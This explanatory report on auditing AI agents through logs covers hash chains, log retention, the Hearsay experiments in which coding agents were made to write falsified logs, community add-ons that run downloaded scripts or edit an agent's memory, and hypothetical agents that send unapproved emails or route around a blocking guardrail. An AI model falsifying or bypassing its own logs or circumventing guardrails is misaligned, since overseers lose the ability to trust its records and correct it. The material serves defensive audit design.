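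If the log can't answer a question, the answer may exist elsewhere. The approver might remember a particular email or have kept a message about it. That could settle a dispute over one email, but nobody will remember 10,000 emails individually.

Some rules can't be checked mechanically even when the log has every field. Nian and colleagues limit their result to rules that a machine can test, such as "this tool requires prior approval". They leave open how to handle a rule like "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". An auditor with the full text of every email would still have to read the emails and judge whether anything in them could identify the customer.

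### How much foresight logging takes

Developers usually cannot repair a gap in the log after an incident, because no later analysis can recover a field that was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere. Nian and colleagues tested a method for identifying which agent wrote which part of a joint text when all agent identifiers had been removed. It scored between 21% and 25% on attribution, while the alternatives scored at most about 4%. But the method works only if developers anticipated the need and embedded a hidden statistical signal in the text as the agents wrote it.

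A log captures unforeseen behaviour only through fields that somebody chose in advance. This weakens the case for relying on logs to deal with such behaviour but doesn't defeat it, because choosing fields takes less foresight than writing rules. A developer who stores the full text of every email needs to foresee only that the agent will send email, not all the ways it could misuse it. Broad logs share this advantage with spending caps, which work even if nobody has predicted how the money might be lost.

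An action log is weakest where an agent acts through a channel that nobody thought to record. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found a community-written add-on containing a command to download a script from a website and run it immediately. A log of the agent's commands would include that command but not what the script did. If the website's owner later replaced the script, investigators might never learn what had run.

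The scan also found an add-on that told the agent to edit its own memory file, which affects its behaviour in later sessions. A log that restarted with each session could record strange behaviour on Friday but omit the Monday edit that caused it. The test rig in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records every change to the agent's files, so it would record the edit.

A missing field can also mislead people who don't realise it is missing. The ComplexDiscovery essay describes a log with no field for uncertainty. Six months later the organisation reads its log, finds no uncertainty and sincerely reports that the agent was not uncertain. The essay also claims that operators design their logs as the first draft of a legal defence. ComplexDiscovery attaches a mock cross-examination in which that claim about motive does not hold up, though the point about design does. Investigators should therefore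 ask for the log's list of fields as well as its entries.

Developers can do the same check before deployment by writing down the rules the agent must follow, listing the fields needed to test each rule and comparing that list with the log. Nian and colleagues propose that developers also publish an "Auditability Card", a short summary of what the log covers and what happens if it goes missing. In the sample card for Aegis, their program for screening an agent's actions, they disclose that its records do not cover the full chain of delegation between agents.

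### How long the record lasts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 that had just left Portland, Oregon. The crew returned to Portland. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. The cockpit voice recorder stored only the latest two hours, and nobody pulled its circuit breaker after landing, so it recorded over the flight. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The loss hampered the investigation of the crew's difficulties in communicating, according to *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026).

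A serious crash cuts the power to the cockpit voice recorder, which stops it and preserves the last two hours of audio. After a less serious incident, the recorder keeps overwriting older audio until somebody switches it off. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites an NTSB list of 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the relevant audio was overwritten, and at least 14 more by January 2024. In one of them, at San Francisco in 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft on it before climbing away. The recording was overwritten before the airline understood how serious the incident was.

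The remedy is a 25-hour recorder, which Europe has required on large new aircraft since 2021. In the United States, a 2024 law and the FAA's rule of February 2026 require one on airliners built since 16 May 2025. According to the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, smaller new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder must have a 25-hour one starting in February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight, and existing airliners have until 16 May 2030.

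The longer recording adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that carry one would cost about $582 million in equipment. The FAA cited uncertainty about such costs as one reason for leaving existing aircraft out of its own rule. Even a 25-hour recorder will lose the recording of an incident that goes unreported for a few days while the aircraft keeps flying. Godlewski reports that in July 2026 the FAA still had to advise airlines to cut the recorder's power after an incident.

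The people affected by an AI agent's mistake may not notice it for weeks. Whether there is still anything to investigate then depends on how long companies keep the log data. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Detection is most likely to miss unforeseen behaviour, so the longer period may not apply to it. For example, an ordinary-looking email that leaked a customer's details might come to light on day 40, after the default period had ended.

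Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a fuller investigation impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility criteria could at least reduce misuse. The customer can still log what it sent and received, but it may have no record of what happened inside the provider's system. For agents that handle money or reach sensitive information, Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention even before anything has gone wrong.

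Customers have good reasons to want deletion, since a log that records everything also records private messages and medical details. Pilots had similar worries about the 25-hour recorder. The FAA received privacy objections from 37 commenters, including several pilots' unions. Some feared that employers would use the recordings for discipline, and others feared that crews would speak less freely, which would make flying less safe. The FAA answered that its rules forbid it to use recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate. However, it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the device back. The operator of an AI agent often has the log from the start.

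Nian and colleagues note that comprehensive logs can also conflict with the principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but have not established which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit. Redaction can recreate the missing-field problem. If the company in the earlier example deletes recipients' addresses from its log, it protects its customers' privacy but can no longer check whom the agent was writing to.

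The EU's AI Act will set a minimum period for keeping logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk. As ComplexDiscovery explains, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months. A deployer that relied on a provider's 30-day copy would fall about five months short of the six-month minimum.

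None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Courts can demand records sooner. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the court issued a broad order to preserve data from then on, which a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced.

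An international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to completion. Its final draft went to a ballot on 28 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery listed the result and publication among things to watch for in the autumn. A published standard could give developers a common format to start from. It could not cover every company's own rules, so a company that requires approval for customer emails would still have to check that its log has a field for approvals.

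## Whether the log itself can be trusted

Suppose the company that requires approval for customer emails adds the missing field to its log, and a customer then complains about an email. The log shows a manager's approval, but someone may have filled in the manager's name after the complaint arrived. The agent may also have sent the customer a second email that isn't in the log. Even if the log is accurate and complete, the company may refuse to hand it over.

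A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it, so an altered entry is a failure of integrity. An email missing from the log is a failure of completeness. A refusal to show the log is a problem of custody, which concerns who holds the log and who may read it. Cryptography mainly protects integrity, so a company can truthfully advertise a tamper-evident log that omits half of what its agent did.

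### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good cryptographic hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint stored with each entry covers both that entry and the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function, e₁, e₂ and e₃ are three log entries, and + means joining two pieces of text, then

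h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(e₂ + h₁)

h₃ = H(e₃ + h₂)

Suppose a guardrail blocked an agent's email, the agent found another way to send it, and someone later changed "blocks" to "allows" in the log's second entry. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent drafts email | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 2. Guardrail blocks email (now "allows") | b40 | 3d8 |
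| 3. Agent sends email | e92 | 50f |

An auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the beginning. Entry 1 still matches. Entry 2 has new text, so its fingerprint comes out as 3d8 instead of b40. The text of entry 3 is unchanged, but its fingerprint also covers entry 2's fingerprint, so it no longer matches either. Every later entry would fail in the same way.

However, whoever edited entry 2 can also replace b40 with 3d8 and e92 with 50f. All the fingerprints then match, and an auditor who has only this file will find nothing wrong. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

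The remedy is to give a fingerprint to somebody else. If a regulator or a public time-stamping service received e92 on the day of the email, the edit can be detected because the chain now ends in 50f. A fingerprint deposited this way is called a checkpoint. It protects all earlier entries, but not later ones, without revealing their contents. A company that deposits a checkpoint every midnight can still rewrite that day's entries undetected until the next deposit.

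Digital signatures have a similar weakness. A signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the entry. An intruder without the key cannot forge one, but a company that holds its own key can rewrite its log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Their scale leaves out who holds the key and whether an outsider has a checkpoint, which matter most when the log's owner is under suspicion.

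In the draft standard for the ethical black box by Winfield and colleagues, each record ends with a checksum. The draft calls for a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash function, which it leaves "to be determined", but the checksum field has eight hexadecimal characters, enough for only 32 bits. Even so, if a failing memory chip garbles a record, a good 32-bit checksum has only about a one in four billion chance of still matching.

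Anyone can alter a record and compute a new checksum for it without changing any other record, because each checksum covers only its own. Depositing the checksums with an outsider would help only a little, since non-cryptographic functions are not designed to stop someone from constructing a different record with the same checksum. The draft is open for comment and could adopt a cryptographic chain with outside checkpoints.

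### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written, but not whether the log was false to begin with. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Aider, a coding agent. As in most agents, the code that connects Aider's model to its tools also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log and then made Aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the logs hadn't been altered since Aider wrote them.

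Logs can also lose events without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped replies for this reason, or because a call was invalid, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Nothing in the logs would have made an auditor suspicious. Across five agents, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

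Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. In one study, researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether the logs had been altered. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each log, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

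An independent record covers the same events as the agent's log but is written by something the agent does not control. Dai and colleagues kept one by watching two points that an agent cannot avoid: its messages to and from the model, and its actions on the computer, such as starting a program or changing a file. They then compared the two records, looking for events missing from the agent's log and for log entries with no match in the independent record, which must have been invented or altered.

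The comparison exposed all 28 of Aider's false logs, but this test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting any logs. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it did find SWE-agent's missing replies in 15 of them.

Another experiment showed why it helps to record both the messages sent to the model and the programs that run. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The record of messages therefore contained the same false result as the log. The record of programs still contained the test's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Every run in the study was a coding task of at most seven minutes,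 so the results may not apply to an agent that handles email and payments for weeks.

Few developers seem to provide a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Dai and colleagues had an AI model review the source code of 16 agent frameworks, citing the relevant lines, and it found no such record in any of them. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 had nothing comparable. A second model agreed with the first on 15 of the 16. No human reviewer checked this particular finding.

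Auditors have long held that if an agent can write to its own log, that log cannot be the only evidence of what the agent did.

### The cost of a protected log

Delay is a weak reason to leave a log unprotected. Nian and colleagues reported that Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action over 1,000 consecutive actions, including the time taken to write a signed, hash-chained record. For 99% of the actions, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a fast response. However, an action that Aegis refers to a person has to wait until that person answers.

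Storage for an independent record is also manageable. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, it needed only 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. The researchers used 2.78 times the space because two of the agents rewrote their entire log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

The software around the log may take more work to secure than the log itself. An attacker who can run commands on the agent's computer may be able to switch the log off or change it. Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan that checked the source code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for weaknesses without running the code. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

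The scan found 617 suspected weaknesses in code, but placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. It did not check for altered or missing log entries. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is true if the attacker can reach the log, but a log kept by a separate machine could still record the malicious command accurately.

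Nian and colleagues' third measurement covers missing logs. The hidden-signal method described in the previous section correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text in groups of four to six agents. The much lower scores reported there come from a harder test without agent identifiers, and they are too low to justify assigning blame. The method recovers only who wrote each passage, so it cannot show whether an agent followed a rule or repair an altered log.

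### The March emails

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) starts from a statement a company might make to a customer, such as "a person approves every external email". Before looking at any evidence, an auditor has to settle which version of the policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would show whether it is true, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict. The claim "our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it specifies none of these.

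The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if the evidence shows that the auditor has a record of every relevant action and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Zhao adds three conditions that matter especially for agents:

- An independent record must cover every relevant action.
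- The approval must apply to the exact action, including details such as the recipient and the attachment, and something other than the agent must record it.
- The auditor must check completeness separately from integrity.

Zhao proves under stated assumptions that a claim cannot be supported without them. The central step compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both approved. In the other, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log lists a and b in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", since "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are also the same.

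The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit events but never invent them. The experiment with Aider showed that software can easily do both, so an auditor should also look for entries in the agent's log that have no match in the independent record. Zhao also recommends this two-way comparison.

A worked example considers one firm's claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E. Zhao invented the records for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The firm claims that all such emails in March 2026 met this policy. The agent writes one log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

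In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address. From this the auditor can tell what the agent could do but not what it did in March, so they can't determine whether the claim is true.

In state B, the auditor has all three records for one email. A person approved it at 10:02:11, the agent logged it at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint are the same in all three records. This email met the policy, but the auditor still needs the same evidence for every other email in March.

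In State C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under a user's account, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval for this email. The user may well have wanted to send it, but a click that only the agent recorded does not count as approval under this policy. The email therefore violated the policy, and the claim is contradicted.

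In state D, the agent's log records no approval for another email, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving its data. Someone may have approved the email, so the auditor cannot decide whether it was a violation and should not report it as one. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

In state E, the agent's log is signed, hash-chained and passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No approval matches the fourth email, but whether the agent committed a violation is also undecidable, because the auditor doesn't know who sent it.

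Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sends each email and check for an approval before delivery. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, so it is a good place both to keep an independent record and to stop unapproved emails. A firm that has already built everything needed to audit the approval rule could also enforce it with little extra work.

Another limit of the example is that the firm runs both the gateway and the authorisation server, even though they are independent of the agent. Zhao's proof treats the teams in charge of them as outsiders whose records are accurate, which a customer suing the firm may not accept.

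### Who holds the record

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a detailed record can exist for years without reaching the people who need it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. McGee said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

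According to Electrek (2025), within about three minutes of the fatal crash, the car had combined its camera video with data from its internal network and event recorder in a single file, called a collision snapshot, and uploaded it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. According to court testimony, this was standard practice.

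For more than five years, neither the police nor the plaintiffs could obtain the snapshot. About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's Autopilot computer and its media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. Riso testified that he would have used the missing data in his report and would have told the federal agencies asking about the crash, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

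In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the highway patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker working with the plaintiffs objected because the unit might install updates as it started and destroy the evidence. After long negotiations he received a forensic copy of the unit's contents. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

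Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of a manager on its Autopilot team, who said someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server's copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, though Electrek describes years of deception. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

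In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the damages, including punitive damages, was about $243 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that the evidence about the missing data had unfairly prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and wants the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to find defects and to find that the driver was misled (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was pending in autumn 2026.

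The plaintiffs' difficulty in this dispute was getting the data, not detecting altered entries, which is what a hash chain is for. The recovered data showed the car detecting another vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and both sides relied on the resulting video at trial. The plaintiffs obtained it because the police had kept the hardware and the car had not yet overwritten the file. If the car had also sent the snapshot's fingerprint to a regulator, it would have been much harder to miss that Tesla had received a crash file, but the plaintiffs would still have needed someone to give them the file. Courts can draw conclusions when a party withholds evidence, as a later section explains, but only if someone can show that the evidence existed.

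Stronger protection can make the custody problem worse, because encryption that keeps intruders from altering a log also keeps investigators from reading it unless someone besides the manufacturer has a key. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been tightening access to crash data and that he would not be able to extract it after a similar accident today.

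## How a log can reveal the misuse of priority rules

A priority rule determines which of two conflicting rules, commands or claims prevails. People can abuse these rules and machines can misapply them, often without anyone noticing at the time. An investigator who has a complete, trustworthy log and permission to read it can often find such cases afterwards.

### What priority rules rank

Some priority rules rank a machine's own rules. The most famous example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which robots may not harm people, must obey orders unless that would harm someone, and must protect themselves unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. Language models have a similar ranking for instructions. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, outrank the user's requests, and both outrank text that comes from a tool, such as the contents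 of a web page. If a shop's developer forbids refunds above £100 and a customer asks the shop's agent for £500, the agent should follow the developer's instruction. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests whether models follow this ranking, which it takes from earlier work by Wallace and colleagues.

Other priority rules let one user go before the rest. Traffic gives way to an ambulance, and a hospital laboratory tests an urgent blood sample before the routine ones. These rules usually take effect when somebody claims that a case is urgent.

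An emergency override, or break-glass access, goes further than a priority rule because it suspends a limit altogether. For medical records, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the clinician must also state a justification. A false claim to priority delays other users, while a false override can reveal a patient's diagnosis to someone with no legitimate reason to know it.

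### Why misuse is hard to prevent

Suppose a nurse calls a delivery robot off its round, saying that a patient is bleeding. The robot cannot see the patient to check. The patient may die if it refuses a true claim, whereas granting a false one delays someone else's delivery.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the harm from refusing a true claim and D the harm from granting a false one. Granting the claim does less harm on average when

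(1 − p)D < pL

which is the same as

p > D / (D + L)

If L is 1,000 times as large as D, the robot should grant any claim that has more than about a 0.1% chance of being true. In practice it will grant nearly all of them, and staff will soon learn that calling a request an emergency gets it granted. The formula also treats each claim separately. Once false claims become common, they start to delay true emergencies, and D then has to include the harm from those delays as well as the late delivery.

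Hospitals face the same choice with medical records. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy.

*Advanced encryption schemes in multi-tier heterogeneous internet of things* describes a method that lets a cloud storage provider open encrypted data once, in an emergency, without the owner's key. Encryption can't establish whether a claim of emergency is true, and according to this survey, the hardest part is telling whether someone is entitled to this access. But the method makes every opening publicly detectable, which helps a later reviewer.

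Some claims can be submitted with supporting evidence. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes that a clinician's emergency request include biometric proof of the patient's identity and readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The system infers the patient's condition from the readings and releases only the relevant parts of the record. In simulations, it withheld most of the irrelevant material. But a patient with a dangerous drug allergy may have normal readings until someone gives them the drug, so a system that required abnormal readings would sometimes refuse a doctor who had good reason to see the record.

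### Forms of misuse

A priority rule can go wrong in at least five ways:

- **A false claim.** A member of staff marks a routine delivery as an emergency to finish a shift early.
- **A true claim stretched too far.** A doctor opens an unconscious patient's record to look for allergies and goes on to read old psychiatric notes, or is still reading the record a week later.
- **A claim by someone not entitled to make it.** A visitor presses the staff emergency button, or a web page contains text that poses as an instruction from an agent's developer.
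- **A wrong ranking by the machine.** A robot obeys an order to hurry although its rule against pushing past people ranks higher.
- **A rule that should have applied but did not.** A real emergency request waits while the robot finishes delivering laundry.

"Misuse" describes the machine's errors only loosely, since they may be unintended. A single error can involve both a person and a machine. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection (hidden instructions like those in the EchoLeak attack) as a ranking failure when the model then acts against a higher-priority instruction. In such a case, the attacker made a claim they weren't entitled to make, and the model ranked it too high.

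### The audit in steps

An auditor can look for these errors as follows:

1. Find each action in which one rule, command or claim displaced another.
2. Identify the rule that the system cited and who invoked it. Check that this person or program was entitled to invoke it, and that the rule does outrank the one it displaced.
3. Test the rule's condition against an independent record. If the rule requires an emergency, look for one in a record that neither the claimant nor the machine controls.
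4. Test the scope and duration. Compare what the exception allowed with what the emergency required, and check that the exception ended when the emergency did.
5. Compare how often different users, wards or models invoke the rule.

The rule the system cited may not be the one that determined its choice. The next section covers this question of causes.

A search for displaced claims will miss the emergency that had to wait for the laundry, because the robot displaced no claim in that case. To find it, the auditor has to start from the independent record and look for emergencies with no matching exception in the robot's log.

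Unlike the other steps, comparing rates requires no outside evidence about individual cases. It helps the auditor decide where to look first, but it cannot show that any single claim was false. A ward that invokes the rule six times as often as its neighbours may be abusing it, or it may have sicker patients.

### Why the log must hold the option that lost

Suppose the robot's log contains the entry "14:05, blood sample from ward 6 to laboratory, emergency". An auditor can check whether ward 6 had an emergency at 14:05 but cannot tell whether the sample delayed another delivery. The robot may have been idle, or the trip may have made an antibiotic for ward 2 arrive 25 minutes late. If the log also lists the requests that were waiting at 14:05, with their priorities and the times they were received, the auditor can see which delivery was delayed, how long it waited and whether it should have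 gone first.

Nian and colleagues showed that an auditor can check a rule only if the log holds every field the rule needs. A priority rule compares two things, so the log needs fields about both. If a robot logs only its completed deliveries, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the robot ranked them correctly, even if its record of those actions is perfect.

One design for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems records one kind of losing option, the change that was refused. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) puts a separate program, the broker, between the agent and the systems it changes. The agent has no credentials of its own. Before each change, the broker checks that an earlier approval matches the request and is still valid. If a check fails, the broker refuses the change and writes a signed record of which check failed and why.

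In the running example, an agent has approval to open a port in a firewall for part of a network. Before the agent acts, somebody decommissions that part of the network, so the broker refuses the request. A log of completed changes would omit the refused request. The broker's record shows what the agent requested and which rule prevailed.

He and Yu keep human emergency overrides outside this path, with separate authentication and auditing. This stops an agent from declaring its own emergency. An auditor also has to combine two logs to find out whether an administrator's override displaced an agent's request.

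For a language model, the losing option is an instruction, so the log has to keep the system prompt, the user's message and the tool output in full. A log of only the model's replies cannot show which instruction it ignored. Rules like Asimov's are harder to audit, because a robot that stands still while someone falls may have broken the first law without refusing a request. To find out, the auditor would need to know which other actions the robot's software could have taken, and ideally which ones it considered and rejected.

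### Justifying an exception afterwards

Anyone who has invoked an emergency rule can think of a good reason for it later. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin et al., 2005) presents a formal system that grants every request for data. An auditor may later ask the agent, which can be a person or a program, to prove that it had permission. The agent can justify an act only by conditions that it logged at the time.

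An entry in the agent's log has three parts:

⟨act, conds, obligs⟩

The first is the action. The second is a set of conditions that the environment certified as true when the agent acted. The third is a set of obligations, meaning things the agent did or promised to do in return for the permission. At the audit, the agent submits a formal proof P that the policy allowed the action. The auditor accepts it only if

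cond(P) ⊆ conds and oblig(P) ⊆ obligs

The proof can rely only on conditions and obligations that are already in the log entry. If an agent logged nothing, the proof cannot rely on any.

Cederquist and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that lets people over 21 drink alcohol if they pay $10. Alice drinks a beer and logs it, with certified facts about her age and the drink, and a reference to her payment. She passes the audit. If she logs nothing and an auditor learns of the beer another way, she fails, even though she is old enough and has paid.

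Conditions change between the act and the audit, which justifies a rule that seems harsh. A permission might hold only from 4 p.m. to 4:30 p.m. on a single day, and nobody can recheck that months later. An agent that follows an honest strategy, acting only when it can prove permission and logging the conditions and obligations it relies on, will pass every audit.

In the hospital, the nurse who called the robot would have to log the patient's bleeding when she claimed priority. A reason she first gave at the audit would not count. The hospital could also attach an obligation to the override, such as filing a report within 24 hours. If the deadline passes and the log contains no report, she fails the audit even if the emergency was real.

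The difficulty is that something trustworthy has to certify the condition. If a bedside monitor can do so on the spot, the robot could perhaps have checked the monitor itself, with less need to take the claim on trust. If nothing can certify the condition, an honest nurse fails the audit along with a dishonest one. The logic is most useful when the evidence exists but checking it would take too long. A hospital could reasonably relax the rule to also accept evidence recorded by someone else at the time, such as a call to the emergency team.

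The system also depends on what the auditor can observe, because an agent will never have to justify an act that it doesn't log and no one sees. Cederquist and colleagues say that agents can misbehave at the risk of being traced, and they intended the system for settings where they thought prevention was infeasible.

Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, apply the logic to electronic health records. Like Povey, they would let staff make exceptions first and answer for them later. In their example, Dr David logs the hospital's policy and the fact that Alice has become his patient, then reads her file. The hospital's privacy officer finds the access in the database's query log, which David does not write, and asks him to justify it. He submits a proof built from his own log.

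A short program checks the proof. Finding the proof is much harder, and that task falls to the person who made the exception, with help from software. This could save a privacy officer a great deal of work, but Dekker and colleagues leave it to the auditors to choose which accesses to question.

### A ward with 120 emergencies

Imagine a hospital whose delivery robots receive 2,000 requests in a month. Staff can mark a request as an emergency, which sends it to the front of the queue.

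| | One ward | All other wards |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 1,600 |
| Marked as emergencies | 120 | 80 |
| Share marked as emergencies | 30% | 5% |

This ward marked 120 requests as emergencies, but at the other wards' rate it would have marked 20. Because of that difference, the auditor starts with this ward and compares its claims with the hospital's emergency-call record, which the switchboard keeps and neither the ward nor the robots can change. Only 24 of the claims match a call.

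The switchboard's record misses some real emergencies. If it includes 90% of them, the 24 matches suggest that about 24 / 0.9 = 27 of the 120 claims were real, which leaves about 93 unexplained. The auditor therefore expects about three of the 96 unmatched entries to be real emergencies, but cannot tell which.

It would be easy to report that the ward misused the rule 93 times. But "unexplained" means only that one particular record contains no explanation. The figure of 90% may be an average for the whole hospital, and this ward could be unusual. If it is an intensive care unit, its staff may treat a collapsing patient themselves without calling anybody. The estimate changes a great deal with this one assumption:

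| Share of the ward's real emergencies that the record catches | Estimated real emergencies | Unexplained claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 93 |
| 50% | 48 | 72 |
| 20% | 120 | 0 |

Other explanations are more mundane. The request form may offer only "routine" and "emergency", so staff who need blood within the hour choose "emergency" as the closer option. The ward's tablet may have "emergency" set as the default. The robots' clock may differ from the switchboard's by enough to prevent their records from being matched correctly.

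The auditor can test some of these explanations. If all 80 emergency claims from the other wards were genuine, a record that catches 90% of genuine emergencies should match about 72 of them. If it matches 70, the record works well elsewhere and something about the first ward needs explaining. If it matches only 16, the same 20% as on the first ward, either the record is much worse than anyone thought or exaggerated claims are common throughout the hospital.

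After that, somebody has to take a sample of the unmatched entries, read the patients' notes and ask the staff. This review may show that a patient was deteriorating and the nurse needed the drug at once, or that most of the sampled entries were for clean linen.

The log can also show how much the unexplained claims mattered, if it includes the losing requests. Perhaps 80 of the 96 claims came at night, when the robots were otherwise idle. The other 16 might have delayed medicines for other wards, so the auditor should look at those first.

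### When exceptions become routine

Access logs from a Norwegian hospital's patient record system show a similar problem. Staff normally had access according to their roles, but they could use an exception to get around the limits. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

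A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives rounded figures for what appears to be the same Norwegian study. About 45% of users authorised their own access, and they opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way. The review also mentions 12,298 staff, but does not make clear whether these were everyone with access or only those who used the exception.

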